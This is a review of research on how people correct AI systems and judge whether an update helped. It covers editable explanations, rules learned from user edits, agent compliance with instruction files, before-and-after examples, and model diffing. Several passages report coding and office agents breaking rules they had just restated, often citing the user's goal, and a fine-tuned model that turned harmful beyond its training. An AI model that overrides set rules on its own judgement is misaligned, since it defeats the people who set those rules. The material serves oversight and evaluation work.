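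It is still unclear how well any of this works over months of use. Huang and colleagues' sessions lasted 15 to 20 minutes, and Richter and colleagues say the long-term effect of their feedback is unknown. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, call for longer evaluations because teachers learn too, and may teach quite differently once they have got to know a robot. The students who mistook the robot's glance for a nod had one short lesson to find out what it meant. An owner who saw the same robot glance at the wrong bin every day might work out what the glance meant, or might stop watching the robot's head.

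## Can an explanation show which rule a correction changed?

The PR2's glance showed a teacher which bin the robot predicted, but not why. If a learner can display its rule, the teacher can see which part of the rule a correction changed and work out what the learner will do with new objects.

An explanation can most easily show which rule a correction changed when the classifier is simple enough to show in full. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes such a classifier in EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email client and sorts messages into hockey and baseball folders. In their method, explanatory debugging, the system explains each prediction and the user corrects the system by editing the explanation.

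### Editing the words behind a prediction

When the user opens a message, EluciDebug shows the words that led to the predicted folder, with more important words in larger type. It also shows how many messages each folder holds, because the classifier favours the fuller folder. Another panel lists every word the classifier uses, each with one bar for hockey and one for baseball. The user can drag a bar up or down, add or remove a word, or label the whole message.

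Kulesza and colleagues derived the design from a set of principles. An explanation should be sound, meaning that everything in it is true of the classifier, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing important, but it shouldn't overwhelm the user. The user should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself. The other three principles concern what happens after a correction:

- **Corrections should be reversible.** Feedback can make a classifier worse, so EluciDebug has an undo button with no limit on the number of steps.
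- **The system should always honour feedback.** People stop correcting a system that seems to ignore them. In a simple version of this classifier, a change to one word would count for less and less as the user labelled more messages, so EluciDebug rescales the change to keep its influence constant.
- **Small changes should be visible.** A green or red arrow marks each number that has just risen or fallen, and a grey background marks each message whose predicted folder has just changed. Like the PR2's speed, the arrows can reveal an update too small to alter the prediction.

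The classifier is a naive Bayes model, which gives each folder a score:

score = folder's share of all messages × probability of each word in the message, multiplied together

The probability of a word in a folder is its count there divided by the total number of words in the folder. Every count includes one imaginary occurrence, so a word the folder has never contained doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. When the user drags a word's bar up, EluciDebug adds more imaginary occurrences of that word.

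Suppose the folders are equally full and the classifier uses only four words, with these counts:

| | ice | goalie | tickets | pitcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hockey** | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| **Baseball** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

For an email containing "ice" and "tickets", hockey scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and baseball scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the classifier wrongly chooses baseball. (The folder shares are equal, so they cancel out.) The user drags up the hockey bar for "ice", which adds six imaginary occurrences. "Ice" now makes up 8 of 16 words in the hockey folder and "tickets" 2 of 16, so hockey scores 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625 and wins.

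| Words in the email | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| **ice, tickets** | Baseball, 56% | Hockey, 56% |
| **pitcher, tickets** | Baseball, 88% | Baseball, 95% |
| **goalie, tickets** | Hockey, 67% | Baseball, 56% |

The second email stays in its folder, although the classifier becomes more confident about it. The word probabilities in a folder have to add up to 1, so raising the probability of "ice" lowers that of every other word in the hockey folder. That is also why the third email moves to the wrong folder, even though it doesn't contain "ice". A user who checked only the email they had corrected would think the correction had worked. With the grey backgrounds, they could spot the new mistake, undo the change and drag the bar less far. Adding two imaginary occurrences instead of six would have moved the first email and left the other two in their folders.

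### What people learned from EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. It started with five labelled messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty participants used the full program, and the other 37 used a version that had no explanations and only let them label messages. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the classifier puts the wrong messages in a folder or misses the right ones.

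| | Explanations and word editing | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages labelled, on average** | 47 | 182 |
| **F1 with the short word list used in the session** | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| **F1 when recalculated with every word in the labelled messages** | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| **Score on a test of how the classifier works, out of 24** | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Each action by someone with the full program improved the classifier more than an action by someone who could only label, about twice as much with the short word list and one and a half times as much with every word. People who could only label took more actions, which could have lowered their average because later actions usually add less, but they were not ahead after an equal number of actions either. They had the higher recalculated score because they had labelled almost four times as many messages. Someone with plenty of messages and time may therefore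 do better by labelling.

The claim that explanations improved understanding by 52% comes from the test scores and is probably too generous. The test described a new classifier for swimming and tennis and asked which topic it would choose for 12 short messages, and why. People from the explanation group also received a list of that classifier's important words, like the one in EluciDebug. Most of their advantage came from words with no obvious link to either sport, where they scored 6.8 out of 8 and the others scored 2.8, but they could have read some of those answers off the list. The list didn't help with the effect of folder size, where they scored 1.8 out of 8 and the others scored 0.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people in both groups got none of the folder size questions right, although EluciDebug had displayed the folder sizes with every prediction.

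### Correcting the reason as well as the answer

EluciDebug can show its reasons because they are the calculation itself. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) introduces CAIPI, an algorithm designed to work with any classifier, including ones too complicated to display. CAIPI picks an example that the classifier is unsure about and shows the user the classifier's prediction and a reason for it. If both are right, the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the right answer. If the prediction is right but the reason is wrong, the user marks the parts of the example that shouldn't have counted.

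For example, a classifier may correctly file an email under hockey, but only because Bob sent it. A user who only confirmed the label would strengthen the mistake. In CAIPI, the user marks "Bob" as irrelevant, and the algorithm makes copies of the email with other names in place of Bob's, all labelled hockey. After training on these copies, the classifier should rely less on the name. CAIPI then picks the next example, and the user can see whether the classifier now relies on better evidence.

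Teso and Kersting tested the correction step on 70,000 pictures of clothing in ten categories. They added a small patch to a corner of each picture. The patch's shade indicated the category in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained on the labels alone got 98% of the training pictures right but only 48% of the test pictures. Adding one corrected copy of each training picture, with a patch of random shade, raised the test result to 82%, and adding five copies raised it to 86%. These corrections came from a program that always correctly identified what was irrelevant, so people would probably achieve less.

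A correction can also be right but have little effect. In another test, two rules fitted every picture equally well, and simulated corrections favoured one of them. A type of classifier that tends to rely on a few features moved clearly towards that rule. Another type, which tends to rely on many features, could represent either rule but barely changed. A message saying that it had trained on the correction would have been true but misleading.

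To see how reasons affect trust, Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three lessons that differed only in the reasons displayed for an AI's predictions. Every lesson had the same pictures, predictions and feedback from a teacher. The predictions were wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two.

| Reasons shown | Students who thought the system had learned to classify correctly | Students who thought it had learned the right rule |
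|---|---|---|
| **None** | 11 of 17 | 6 of 17 |
| **Right by the end** | 13 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| **Still wrong at the end** | 5 of 17 | 2 of 17 |

The students were right to distrust correct answers reached for wrong reasons, since a wrong rule will eventually produce a wrong answer. But they couldn't check whether the displayed reasons were accurate, and inaccurate ones could presumably have changed their trust just as much. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' study, highlighting words didn't significantly affect expectations of improvement, but the students here could see whether the reasons changed from round to round.

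### Teachers who adopt the system's mistakes

Explanations also influence the corrections people give. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), 36 crowd workers taught a classifier to judge whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. Some workers saw only a person's details, some also saw the classifier's prediction, and some saw both with a chart of the five details that most affected the prediction. Adding the chart helped workers who had done well in a practice round answer more accurately than with the prediction alone. It made workers who had done badly less accurate, because they agreed with the classifier more often when it was wrong.

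This is called anchoring, and it undermines the point of asking a person, because the person confirms the classifier's mistake instead of correcting it. The evidence for it is thin. Each group had 12 people, the result was right at the threshold of significance, and the classifiers did not end up measurably worse. The same charts improved people's judgement of the classifier as a whole. Those who saw them trusted an early, poor version less than a later, better one. A chart could therefore help someone decide whether a classifier is ready for use but make them worse at teaching it.

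Anchoring can also affect edits to a text. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) describes a simulated user who wants an article about hot dogs summarised for young children. The system wrongly infers that the user prefers a question-and-answer format and uses it in the draft. The user rewrites the draft for children but keeps the format, so a system that learns from the edit could learn its own error as a user preference.

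A more basic limit is that the displayed reason may not be what drives the prediction. CAIPI gets its reasons from LIME, a tool that randomly alters an example many times, records the classifier's prediction for each version and fits a simple model to those predictions. The user sees the simple model's reasons. Because the alterations are random, these reasons can vary for the same prediction, so Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times and kept the parts that appeared most often. The problem is worse with a large language model. It has far too many weights to list as EluciDebug lists words, and any explanation it writes is also generated text, which may not describe how it arrived at the answer. Developers can train a model to describe what it has learned, but those descriptions also need testing.

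### Writing the correction down as a rule

Many systems avoid this problem by turning each correction into a written rule and adding it to the model's input, as a memory feature does. *ConstitutionMaker* (2023), an early example, converts a user's praise, criticism or rewriting of a chatbot's reply into a principle for later replies. The user can read and change the rule, but must then check whether it is right and whether the model follows it.

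In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a system could work out the right rule from edits alone. When someone edits a draft, their method, CIPHER, prompts a language model to describe the preference behind the edit, then reuses that description for similar documents. Across 200 documents, a simulated user had to edit summaries 31% less and emails 73% less than when the system did not learn from edits.

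The descriptions themselves were often wrong. Gao and colleagues counted one as correct if it was closer to the user's real preference for that kind of document than to the preferences for other kinds. By this lenient standard, about half the descriptions for summaries were correct, compared with 20% for guessing. For emails, the version of CIPHER whose drafts needed the least editing had the least accurate descriptions, with 36% correct against 25% for guessing. Better drafts therefore don't prove that the displayed rule is right. For film reviews, the simulated user wanted direct, concise questions and answers, but near the end of the test the description read "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity". A real user could have deleted "whimsical", but the experiments did not test what happens when people edit the descriptions.

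People also can't check some rules by reading the results. *PREDICT* (2024) points out that several preferences in Gao and colleagues' test hardly affect the text, either because they are vague ("skillful foreshadowing") or because models already write that way ("clear"). Someone who finds "prefers clear writing" in a profile can't tell from any draft whether that line affected it.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people edit what a system had inferred about their tastes. About 900 people made 20 choices each, either between films or between answers to moral dilemmas. The system described their tastes on ten scales, such as emotional depth or humour. After each choice, some participants saw what the system had inferred, for example that they love highly emotional films, and could keep or remove each statement. Others could change the strength of each statement,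 from "skip" to "love". The model made its predictions from these scales alone, so the display was close to what Kulesza and colleagues call sound.

| How people edited the inferences | Change in accuracy on other choices, in percentage points | Preferred the profile that used their edits? |
|---|---|---|
| **Dilemmas, keep or remove** | +4.5 | Yes |
| **Dilemmas, change the strength** | +2.3 | Yes |
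| **Films, keep or remove** | −0.7 (not significant) | Yes |
| **Films, change the strength** | +2.6 | Yes |

In the third row, people preferred a profile that predicted their choices no better than the unedited one, perhaps because they recognised their own edits. The comparison isn't exact, because people judged profiles made with the model's original settings, which gave their edits more weight, and the researchers adjusted those settings before calculating accuracy. Still, people can approve of a profile without checking whether it is accurate.

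### Whether the model follows the rule

Zhou, Guo and colleagues' *TellOnce* (2026) drew its rules from corrections that one person had made to coding agents over about two months. The researchers gave six models 19 new tasks in which 29 of those rules applied, and varied how the models could learn about the rules.

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| **No rules** | 31.6% |
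| **Notes retrieved by a memory system, Mem0** | 42.5% |
| **All the rules as text** | 55.0% |
| **Only the relevant rules as text** | 54.0% |
| **The relevant rules, with checks while the agent worked** | 70.1% |

Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. They also followed almost a third of the preferences when they had no rules, so obeying a displayed rule doesn't prove that the rule caused the behavior.

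TellOnce adds checks to the rules it makes from corrections. Each rule has a scope and exceptions, and where possible TellOnce prepares a test of whether the agent has complied. It then tries each test on examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it. If the agent fails a check, TellOnce can block the action or ask for a revision. In a larger experiment with simulated users, Zhou and colleagues compared the same rules with and without this checking. On one set of tasks, checking reduced the share of responses that broke a preference from 50% to 35% for one model, from 56% to 39% for another and from 85% to 69% for the weakest. On the other set, where agents already followed most rules, checking helped by less than three percentage points.

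Real projects show a similar gap. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared 2,053 checkable instructions from software projects' instruction files with the code changes that agents then made. On average, agents complied with an instruction 59.8% of the time, but the median was 100%, because agents followed many instructions every time and others never. Someone who has written a rule would therefore learn much more from a few checks of that rule than from the average. The figures are rough, since language models wrote the scripts that measured compliance, and only 71% of a sample of those scripts tested the instruction correctly. The study also leaves out instructions that leave no trace in the files, such as "run the linter" (a linter is a tool that checks code for errors).

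Agents have usually seen the rules they break. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on realistic office work, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it in 87 of 98 violations examined. It most often justified the violation by citing the user's goal. An agent restating a rule is therefore weak evidence that it will follow it.

Agents can also follow a rule too faithfully. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) shows that agents follow an out-of-date instruction file even when the code contradicts it. The paper separates instructions, such as running the tests before saving a change, from descriptions of the code, which an agent can check for itself. "Use metric units" is an instruction, while "our clients all use metric units" is a description that one new American client would make false.

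A system can avoid disobeying corrections by turning them into code that it runs. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes one that answers doctors' questions by selecting clinical trials and calculating values from their results. The system used simulated expert corrections to 299 answers to write 24 small programs for the calculations and store 72 approved queries for selecting trials. On 1,201 new questions, the F1 score for calculated values rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. Trial selection did not change, so an expert reading the stored rules would have found 72 queries that had no effect on it.

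## Which before-and-after examples reveal whether an update helped?

The 72 stored queries show that people can't tell from reading a rule whether it improved the system. They have to compare what the system did before the correction with what it does now. Somebody usually has to set up that comparison, because people are poor at noticing on their own that a system has changed.

### Spotting an update that nobody announced

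In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) showed 252 people portraits of American Civil War soldiers and had them search for other photographs of the same soldiers. Each person did eight searches, and for each one the software randomly used one of two Microsoft face recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021. From the second search on, participants said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous search.

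The older of the two models returned 378 possible matches on average and the newer one 20. People could see the number of results for both searches when they answered, yet they were right about whether the model had changed only 48.9% of the time. They said it had changed in 57% of the cases where it had and 62% of the cases where it hadn't. Almost every search used a new portrait, which probably made an unchanged system look different. People judged mainly by how accurate the results seemed, and the number of results had no significant effect on their answers.

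They did rate the newer model as more accurate (34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100) without knowing which one they had used. So they could often tell better results from worse ones but could not link the difference to a change of model. Some thought a single model was varying or adapting.

In a second study, ten regular users of a photo identification site switched freely between the same two models, labelled old and new, for two weeks. They preferred the new one for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19. They gave conflicting explanations of how the new model worked. One thought it looked at hairstyle first, another thought it concentrated on the eyes and nose, and a third thought it read writing on the photographs. Comparing the models helped users choose between them, but didn't give them a reliable idea of what had changed.

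Chatbots can also change without notice. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes daily tests of Anthropic's Claude models in September 2026. On six days, Sonnet 5 gave a later training cutoff date than usual, wrote comments that were 16% longer, and scored proposed reforms lower. The paper concludes that Anthropic was probably running a different model or configuration under the same name. A user of the chat interface could have discovered this only by asking the model about itself. A big change of manner is easier to notice. Users quickly complained that GPT-5 did not behave like GPT-4o, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

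Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, gave people 30 tasks, such as judging whether a mushroom was poisonous, with advice from an AI. Halfway through, they told participants that the AI was being updated and gave each of them one of three new versions. All three gave the same advice on every task, but they differed in how closely their stated reasons resembled the old version's.

People noticed when the reasons changed, especially if they had understood the first version well. This did not reliably affect how often they followed the AI's advice. But those who perceived a bigger change in the reasons tended to think the AI had become more accurate, although all three versions were equally accurate. That result is a correlation among the people who had passed a test on the first version, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of the randomly assigned groups. It fits the belief,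 common among the people who sorted hockey and baseball emails, that updates make systems better.

### Judging an agent after correcting it

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested which examples help people see whether their own corrections improved an agent. The agent moved around a gridworld, a board of squares containing coloured balls and lava. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red one, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for each step. The researchers analysed answers from 280 people, who all knew these scores.

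There were five rounds. In each one, participants watched the agent play a board, then went through its moves and supplied a better one wherever they disagreed. The system did not train on these corrections. It had six agents that the researchers had trained in advance to value the balls and the lava differently. From those close to the current agent, it picked the one with the highest agreement:

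agreement = number of corrected positions where the candidate would make the person's move

Most participants then watched the old and new agents play the same board side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

Whether it did depends on the value of each agent's policy:

V(π) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) over the games that policy π would play

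Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the points earned at each step according to the person's preferences, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later points count for less. An update helps if V(new policy) is greater than V(old policy). The experiment approximated this comparison using the agents' average scores on 18 boards. An agent could therefore improve on the board the person had corrected and still get worse overall.

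| Group | What people saw after each update | People |
|---|---|---|
| **No examples** | A notice, after which the new agent took over automatically | 69 |
| **Replay** | Both agents on the board the person had just corrected | 62 |
| **Random board** | Both agents on one of the 18 boards, picked at random | 76 |
| **Largest contrast** | Both agents on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

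The last group's display followed this rule:

chosen board = the board with the largest |new agent's score − old agent's score|

In the group without examples, 65% of the updates raised the agent's average score, so a person who accepted every update would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The hard part was recognising the harmful updates.

| Correct choices | Replay | Largest contrast |
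|---|---|---|
| **Better agent overall, after a harmful update** | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| **Better agent for the corrected board, after a helpful update** | 89.8% | 77.7% |

The first row works out at 29 of 69 judgements for the replay and 56 of 77 for the largest contrast, so people who saw the replay kept the worse agent more often than not. The replay was bound to make the new agent look good, because the system had picked that agent for agreeing with the person's corrections, some of which were made on the same board.

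Yet people rated the replay higher than the largest contrast for helping them see how their feedback had changed the agent's behaviour, with averages of 5.06 and 4.55. Their preference was reasonable, because the replay shows what happened to the mistake they corrected, although it doesn't show what else changed.

Across all updates, helpful and harmful, the largest-contrast group chose the better agent significantly more often than each of the other groups. The test statistics are too large for one answer per person, so the analysis must have treated several judgements by the same person as independent. This makes the results look somewhat firmer than they are, though less so for the harmful updates, where groups totalling 135 people made 146 judgements.

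After the last round, participants chose whether they or the agent would play once more for a bonus based on the score. The largest-contrast group chose the agent most often, and the difference was significant compared with the random-board group (p = 0.02) but not with the replay group (p = 0.068) or the group without examples (p = 0.078). A p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the displays had no effect, and researchers usually require one below 0.05. These tests were one-sided, meaning they count only differences in the predicted direction, which makes a low p-value easier to reach.

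Choosing the agent more often isn't necessarily better judgement, because some agents were poor. But in the largest-contrast group, people who handed over to the agent had better agents than people who didn't (p = 0.006), and the other groups showed no such difference. This is some evidence of calibrated trust, though determining who should have handed over would also require comparing each agent with the person it would replace.

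Each update in this experiment swapped one finished agent for another. Training on a few corrections might produce smaller or stranger changes, which people could find harder to judge. A more serious limit is that the system used a known score to find the most revealing board. With that score, it could simply report which agent does better on average. People need examples most when nobody has written down exactly what they want, and then there is no known score to use for choosing them.

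### Finding contrasts without a known score

Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, choose examples using the agents' own estimates of how well they are doing. Their program runs two agents together, with one leading. Whenever the second agent would make a different move, the program lets it go its own way for a few steps, records where it ends up and puts it back. The program then ranks the disagreements:

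importance = |V(where the first agent ended up) − V(where the second ended up)|

To calculate V, the program puts both agents' estimates of how good a position is on the same scale and adds them. If one agent overtakes a car on the left and the other on the right, and both end up in the same place, the disagreement has zero importance. Disagreements with the highest importance become short video clips.

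Amitai and Amir tested the clips on 74 people, who had to pick the better of two agents at Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. For all three pairs of agents, people chose correctly more often with these clips than with clips selected for each agent separately. A second test asked 45 people which agent in a driving game gave more weight to a goal such as speed or distance from other cars. Here, the clips had a clear advantage for only one pair, which the researchers attributed mostly to an unlucky selection in the other set of clips.

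These were separately trained agents, not one agent before and after a correction. The method also relies on each agent's estimates, so if a correction had taught the new agent to value the wrong thing, that error would affect which examples the program treated as important.

Two agents may disagree because they have different aims or because one is less capable, and someone deciding whether to keep an update would want to know which. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) tries to separate these cases by letting both agents continue from the point where they disagree. If one rates its own outcome far higher than the other rates its own, the method treats the disagreement as a difference in ability. A gridworld agent that takes the long way round the lava after an update may have learned a new preference, while one that gets stuck in a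 corner has probably lost a skill.

For classifiers, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, compare the reasons behind predictions. They measure how much a version's score for its answer falls when a feature of the example is replaced by a typical value. They then subtract the old version's result from the new one's:

change in reliance on a feature = its contribution in the new version − its contribution in the old version

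Hemmat and Fatemi's method could show that a correction had made an email sorter rely more on "ice" and less on "tickets". In tests on 45 pairs of small classifiers, it correctly found no change in the ten most important features after some trivial changes of settings. But the correlation between the change in reliance and the change in output averaged 0.81 for one type of classifier and only 0.17 for another, so the method doesn't reliably indicate how much behaviour changed. Hemmat and Fatemi did not test whether the results help people, so for now the method is at most a tool for developers.

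### How a few examples can mislead

In Amitai and Amir's Frogger test, some people who saw the separately chosen clips rejected the best player because it seemed indecisive. The researchers trace this to a single clip in which the frog jumped back and forth between logs. The new method's clips of the driving game also gave a wrong impression by chance: they showed a cautious agent in an empty lane, where it could drive fast, so it looked less concerned about keeping its distance. People's confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of clips, although their accuracy often did.

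Even examples chosen at random say little if there are only a few of them. Suppose an update halves an assistant's failure rate, from 10% to 5%. The chance of seeing no failures in ten trials is

- before the update, 0.9¹⁰ = 35%
- after the update, 0.95¹⁰ = 60%

An engineer who requests ten reports after a correction and finds no mistakes could easily have had the same result without any update. Comparing ten reports from each version doesn't help much either. If the update cut the failure rate from 10% to 5%, the new version would have fewer failures in slightly under half of such comparisons, the same number in about a third, and more in about 18%. The engineer would need roughly 435 reports per version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

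Giving both versions the same requests can reduce the number of requests needed. About 160 would be enough if the update caused no new failures and each version always answered a given request the same way. Chatbots can answer the same request differently each time, so the real number would be higher.

Choosing the examples with the largest contrast gets around the problem of small numbers, but it can exaggerate a change or even reverse it. Consider two invented updates to a gridworld agent, tested on 18 boards:

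| | Change on each of 17 boards | Change on the last board | Average change | What the largest contrast shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First update** | +0.5 | +6 | +0.8 | The new agent winning by 6 |
| **Second update** | +1 | −6 | +0.6 | The new agent losing by 6 |

Both updates help a little, but the display makes the first look like a huge improvement and would lead most people to reject the second. Solomon and colleagues' participants still judged better with this kind of display, so for their agents the largest difference must usually have correctly shown whether an update helped. This may not be true of other systems.

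Whoever chooses the before-and-after examples can make an update look helpful or harmful. Suppose the old version of an assistant uses the wrong units in 100 of 1,000 reports and the new version does so in 50. The update might have fixed 80 reports and introduced errors in 30 that used to be right. A company could show five of the 80, while a critic could show five of the 30. All of these examples would be genuine, but readers of either set wouldn't learn that the other 890 reports were as right or wrong as before.

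In 2023, researchers tested whether the March and June versions of GPT-4 could tell if a number was prime, using 500 numbers. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that always guesses "prime" would score 100%, and one that always guesses "not prime" would score zero, although neither can do the task. The article argued that GPT-4 had only switched from one guess to the other.

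Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time* also reports results for a mixture of prime and composite numbers, on which accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. If the two kinds were equally common, guessing would be right about half the time, which is close to the later score and well below the earlier one. The June version therefore seems to have been worse at this task, though the drop was only about a third as large as on the one-sided test.

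### What a fair display would contain

No single kind of example does the whole job. The replay shows whether the system fixed the mistake, and the largest contrast is better at exposing harm elsewhere. Solomon and colleagues suggest combining the two, but they have not tested a combination. A fair display would need similar and unrelated cases as well, together with overall rates. For the engineer who corrected the bridge report, it could look like this:

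| Part of the display | Example | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| **The corrected case** | The bridge report, requested again | The correction had no effect |
| **Similar cases** | Reports on a tunnel and a dam | The assistant learned about this bridge only |
| **Unrelated cases** | A weather email to a relative in Ohio, a quotation from an American building code | The assistant now uses metres and Celsius where it shouldn't |
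| **Overall rates** | Of 1,000 requests, how many the update fixed, how many it spoiled and how many stayed the same | The other examples are unusual |

The corrected case needs a realistic test. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares the usual laboratory tests of edited facts with tests closer to real use. With one editing method, accuracy on the edited questions was 100% in the laboratory test but only 56% in the realistic one, and accuracy on reworded questions dropped from 95% to 47%. The engineer should therefore see complete reports that the AI writes in new chats, in response to the kind of request people normally make.

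The fairest way to choose the similar and unrelated cases is to draw them at random from requests set aside before the update. The display can then add the largest contrasts, ideally the biggest improvement and the biggest deterioration, under a separate label so that nobody mistakes them for typical results. For the second invented update, a viewer would have seen the loss of 6 points next to an ordinary gain of 1.

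The overall rates should count new mistakes separately from old ones. A fall from 100 errors to 50 doesn't show that 30 of the 50 are in reports the AI got right before the update, and those may be ones the engineer had learned not to check. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports that a more accurate update can make a person and an AI perform worse together if the changes don't match what the person has learned to expect.

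People may give the rates too little weight when vivid examples appear beside them. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that people's trust depends on both the accuracy they are told and the accuracy they observe, and that what they observe can change the effect of what they are told. This is another reason to make most of the examples typical. If the reported failure rate is 5% but two of the four examples are failures, a viewer could reasonably wonder which to believe.

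The work needed to produce before-and-after examples depends on how the correction was used. If it was stored as a note, the product could run a sample of the engineer's past requests with and without the note and compare the results. If it went into training with millions of others, the company could compare the old and new models once for everyone, but this would show only the effect of the update as a whole.

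Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure. A program can count reports that use feet, but if the engineer had asked for reports that sound less pompous, a person or another model would have to judge each one and might disagree with the engineer. The unrelated cases are even harder because a chatbot can receive almost any request, whereas the gridworld study could use 18 boards to represent everything its agent might face. Finding changes in a chatbot that nobody thought to test for therefore requires automated comparison of the two models.

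## How can one find out what training changed in a language model?

A developer who wants to know what an update taught a model can start with the training data, but the model may have learned things that nobody would find by reading that data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined a model that had acquired a strong preference for cats after other researchers fine-tuned it only on sequences of numbers. Another model in the study was trained on risky financial advice and became harmful on other subjects too. A developer reading the training data would have seen the risky financial advice, but not the preference for cats or the harmful behavior on other subjects.

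Test questions can also miss changes, because they cover only what somebody thought to ask. Few people, for example, would ask a model trained on numbers about its favourite animal. Model diffing gets around this by comparing two versions of a model and looking for differences that nobody specified in advance.

| What the method compares | What the tester needs from both versions | What the tester gets |
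|---|---|---|
| **Written answers** | Permission to send requests | Sentences such as "the new version gives shorter answers" |
| **Scores for the next token** | The score of every possible token, and a shared vocabulary | Lists of words that training made more likely |
| **Internal activity** | The weights | Words, sample texts or descriptions that someone has to interpret |

### Comparing what two versions write

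Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two methods that need only the models' answers. One of them, the summarising method, works like this:

1. Both versions answer 1,000 requests from WildChat, the archive in which O'Brien and colleagues looked for users' misconceptions.
2. Another language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences.
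3. A program groups similar differences, and the language model sums up each group in a sentence.
4. The program attributes the group to whichever version most of its differences point to, and drops the group if fewer than 65% agree.
5. A language model acting as judge checks each sentence against answers to 500 new requests, without knowing which version the sentence is supposed to describe.

The last step produces two numbers:

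frequency = requests where the judge sees the difference ÷ all requests

accuracy = requests where the judge picks the expected version ÷ requests where it sees the difference

A judge that guessed would have an accuracy of about 50%.

The other method, the feature method, passes the answers through a separate "reader" model. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks the reader's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable pattern in the text. The method then reports the features that turn up more often for one version's answers. These differences tend to be narrower than the ones the summarising method finds. For example, where the summarising method reported that a version used tables, the feature method reported that it used more pipe and hyphen characters.

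Kempf and colleagues tried both methods on two models whose training they knew. Researchers had fine-tuned one on risky financial advice, and both methods found that it now gave harmful advice. Researchers had trained the other to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman, and both methods missed this. The table gives some of the summarising method's findings.

| Training | Difference reported in the fine-tuned version | Frequency | Accuracy |
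|---|---|---|---|
| **Risky advice** | Unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |
| **Risky advice** | Much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| **Risky advice** | Incorrect or invented facts | 39.1% | 71.3% |
| **Female user** | Much shorter answers | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| **Female user** | Repetition | 13.6% | 94.1% |
| **Female user** | Incorrect or invented facts | 26.5% | 72.0% |

The most important change in the first model was harmful advice. It was also the rarest of the three, appearing in 17 of the 500 requests. A developer who published only the common changes would have left it out.

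The methods also found differences between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model from Google. The newer one used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and typeset equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. Google had not documented either change. But the methods were less accurate here, averaging 63% for the summarising method and 72% for the feature method, compared with more than 87% for both on the two test models. An ordinary update probably changes many things slightly, and only in some contexts.

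### When a correction is missing from the list

The training did make the model assume that the user was a woman when Kempf and colleagues asked it questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" But a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat requests as likely to bring out that assumption. Kempf and colleagues then collected 200 answers to each of the 57 from both versions of the model. The assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of these answers, with no significant difference between the versions. The judge was also inconsistent. It counted one answer recommending modest dress "especially for women" as assuming a female user, and another with the same recommendation as neutral.

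What the methods reported instead, the shorter, more repetitive and less accurate answers, was real. These were side effects of the fine-tuning.

Suppose a women's clothing shop had asked for this assumption as a correction. The developer trains the model to make it, compares answers to general requests from before and after the training, and tells the shop that they have become shorter and contain more errors. Since the report doesn't mention gender, the shop would reasonably conclude that the correction had failed, even though asking the new version a single question about a wedding would show that it had worked.

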